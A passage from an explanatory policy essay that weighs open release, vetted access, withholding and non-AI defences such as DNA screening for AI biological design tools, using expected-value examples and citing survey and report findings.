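Nobody knows the probability for a real tool. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk* reports an expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with AI capabilities. If one tool accounted for a hundredth of that 1.2-percentage-point increase, it would add about a 1 in 8,300 chance, which favours open release in the example. If it accounted for a tenth, it would add about a 1 in 830 chance, which favours vetted access. But the experts estimated the effect of AI capabilities in general, and an epidemic might kill far fewer than 10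 million people, so the survey isn't enough to decide between the two for any one tool.

Uncertainty about the probability can also change the decision. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tool adds a risk of only 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it adds 1 in 100. The average risk is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the less likely case, and at that level release and withholding are almost equally good. Using only the most likely figure would give an expected loss of 100 lives a year and make release look obviously right.

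A test that could tell the two cases apart would let the developer release the tool in the safe case and withhold it in the dangerous one, saving about 8,900 lives a year on average compared with withholding it in both. Waiting a few months for the result would forgo almost no expected benefit, because immediate release has an expected net benefit close to zero. This is a strong argument for testing before release, which Pannu and colleagues also recommended, but a weaker one for withholding a tool indefinitely when no test is planned.

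Whether to withhold a tool also depends on what else people can use. Suppose a free program already gives attackers 90% of the same help. At an added risk of 1 in 1,000, withholding the new tool prevents only 1,000 of the 10,000 expected deaths. If vaccine developers can use the free program equally well, withholding also means only 1,000 fewer lives saved, so the decision hardly matters. If they can't, perhaps because their partners require better-supported software, withholding could easily do more harm than good. When drug companies have good private tools and attackers have nothing comparable, withholding can remove most of the risk with little loss of research.

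Restricting tools can also slow work on defences that would limit a catastrophe. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which describes a RAND analysis, concludes that biology generally favours attackers and that defenders' one advantage is better access to tools, money and knowledge. Withholding a tool from everyone gives up part of that advantage, but developers can preserve it by giving the tool only to vetted defenders, as OpenAI is trying to do with Rosalind Biodefense.

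### Withhold, control or build other defences

People who accept the first three premises often go straight to one policy, although the argument could lead to any of three.

Withholding a tool is the hardest option to justify. The added risk has to be high, substitutes have to be poor, and controls have to be unable to achieve most of the same reduction in risk with fewer drawbacks. However, a developer can release a withheld tool later but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Temporary withholding is therefore reasonable for a new, untested design tool, but it is hard to defend for a connector to public databases.

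Releasing a tool with controls requires less certainty about the danger, but the controls have to separate users reasonably well. They include vetting, checks on requests and the tiered access that Guerra proposes. Classifiers block some legitimate work, and some honest scientists fail vetting. Developers also choose most of these controls themselves. Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* in September that Anthropic had acted voluntarily against the users in its five cases and that no legal guardrails required it to. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for independent evaluators to have meaningful access to frontier models, which would make it easier to tell when stronger controls are justified.

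Defences outside AI depend least on this argument. Vaccine stockpiles and good outbreak detection are useful against natural diseases even if the third premise is wrong, and against misuse of open-weight models even if the fourth is wrong. Manheim told Transformer that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI", and Batalis thought fixing basic gaps would give the best return. One such gap was that US law did not require DNA screening when they spoke in early 2026, although two senators had introduced a bill to require it.

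Other specialists have different priorities. Ouagrham-Gormley prefers stronger export controls and a system of inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, because both disrupt a secret programme's efforts to acquire skills and join its parts together. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who worked on biosecurity for the FBI, argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. He helped with the first US guidance on screening DNA orders and thinks it dealt much better with what customers were ordering than with why. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends AI-enabled disease surveillance, faster development of treatments, better ways to trace an attack, and safeguards on the models.

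These defences can't replace every control on tools. Pannu and colleagues call DNA screening critical but insufficient, because someone could use a published design in a place that doesn't require screening. In the vaccine example, if outside defences halved the added risk of 1 in 1,000, open release would save a net 5,000 lives a year, the same as vetted access without those defences. Combining vetted access with outside defences would save a net 6,000. The outside defences would also reduce the risk from every other tool, which the calculation leaves out.

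Different organisations are usually responsible for each policy, so adopting one doesn't mean giving up the others. An AI company can decide who uses its connector this month, while a government may need years to pass a screening law or build a surveillance system. RAND's report recommends nine measures that cover information, materials, detection and deterrence. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) also collects policy and technical options for different steps towards a threat. But the policies do compete for money and political attention. A government that spent a year arguing over chatbot connectors and left DNA screening voluntary would have its priorities wrong, even if all five premises were true.
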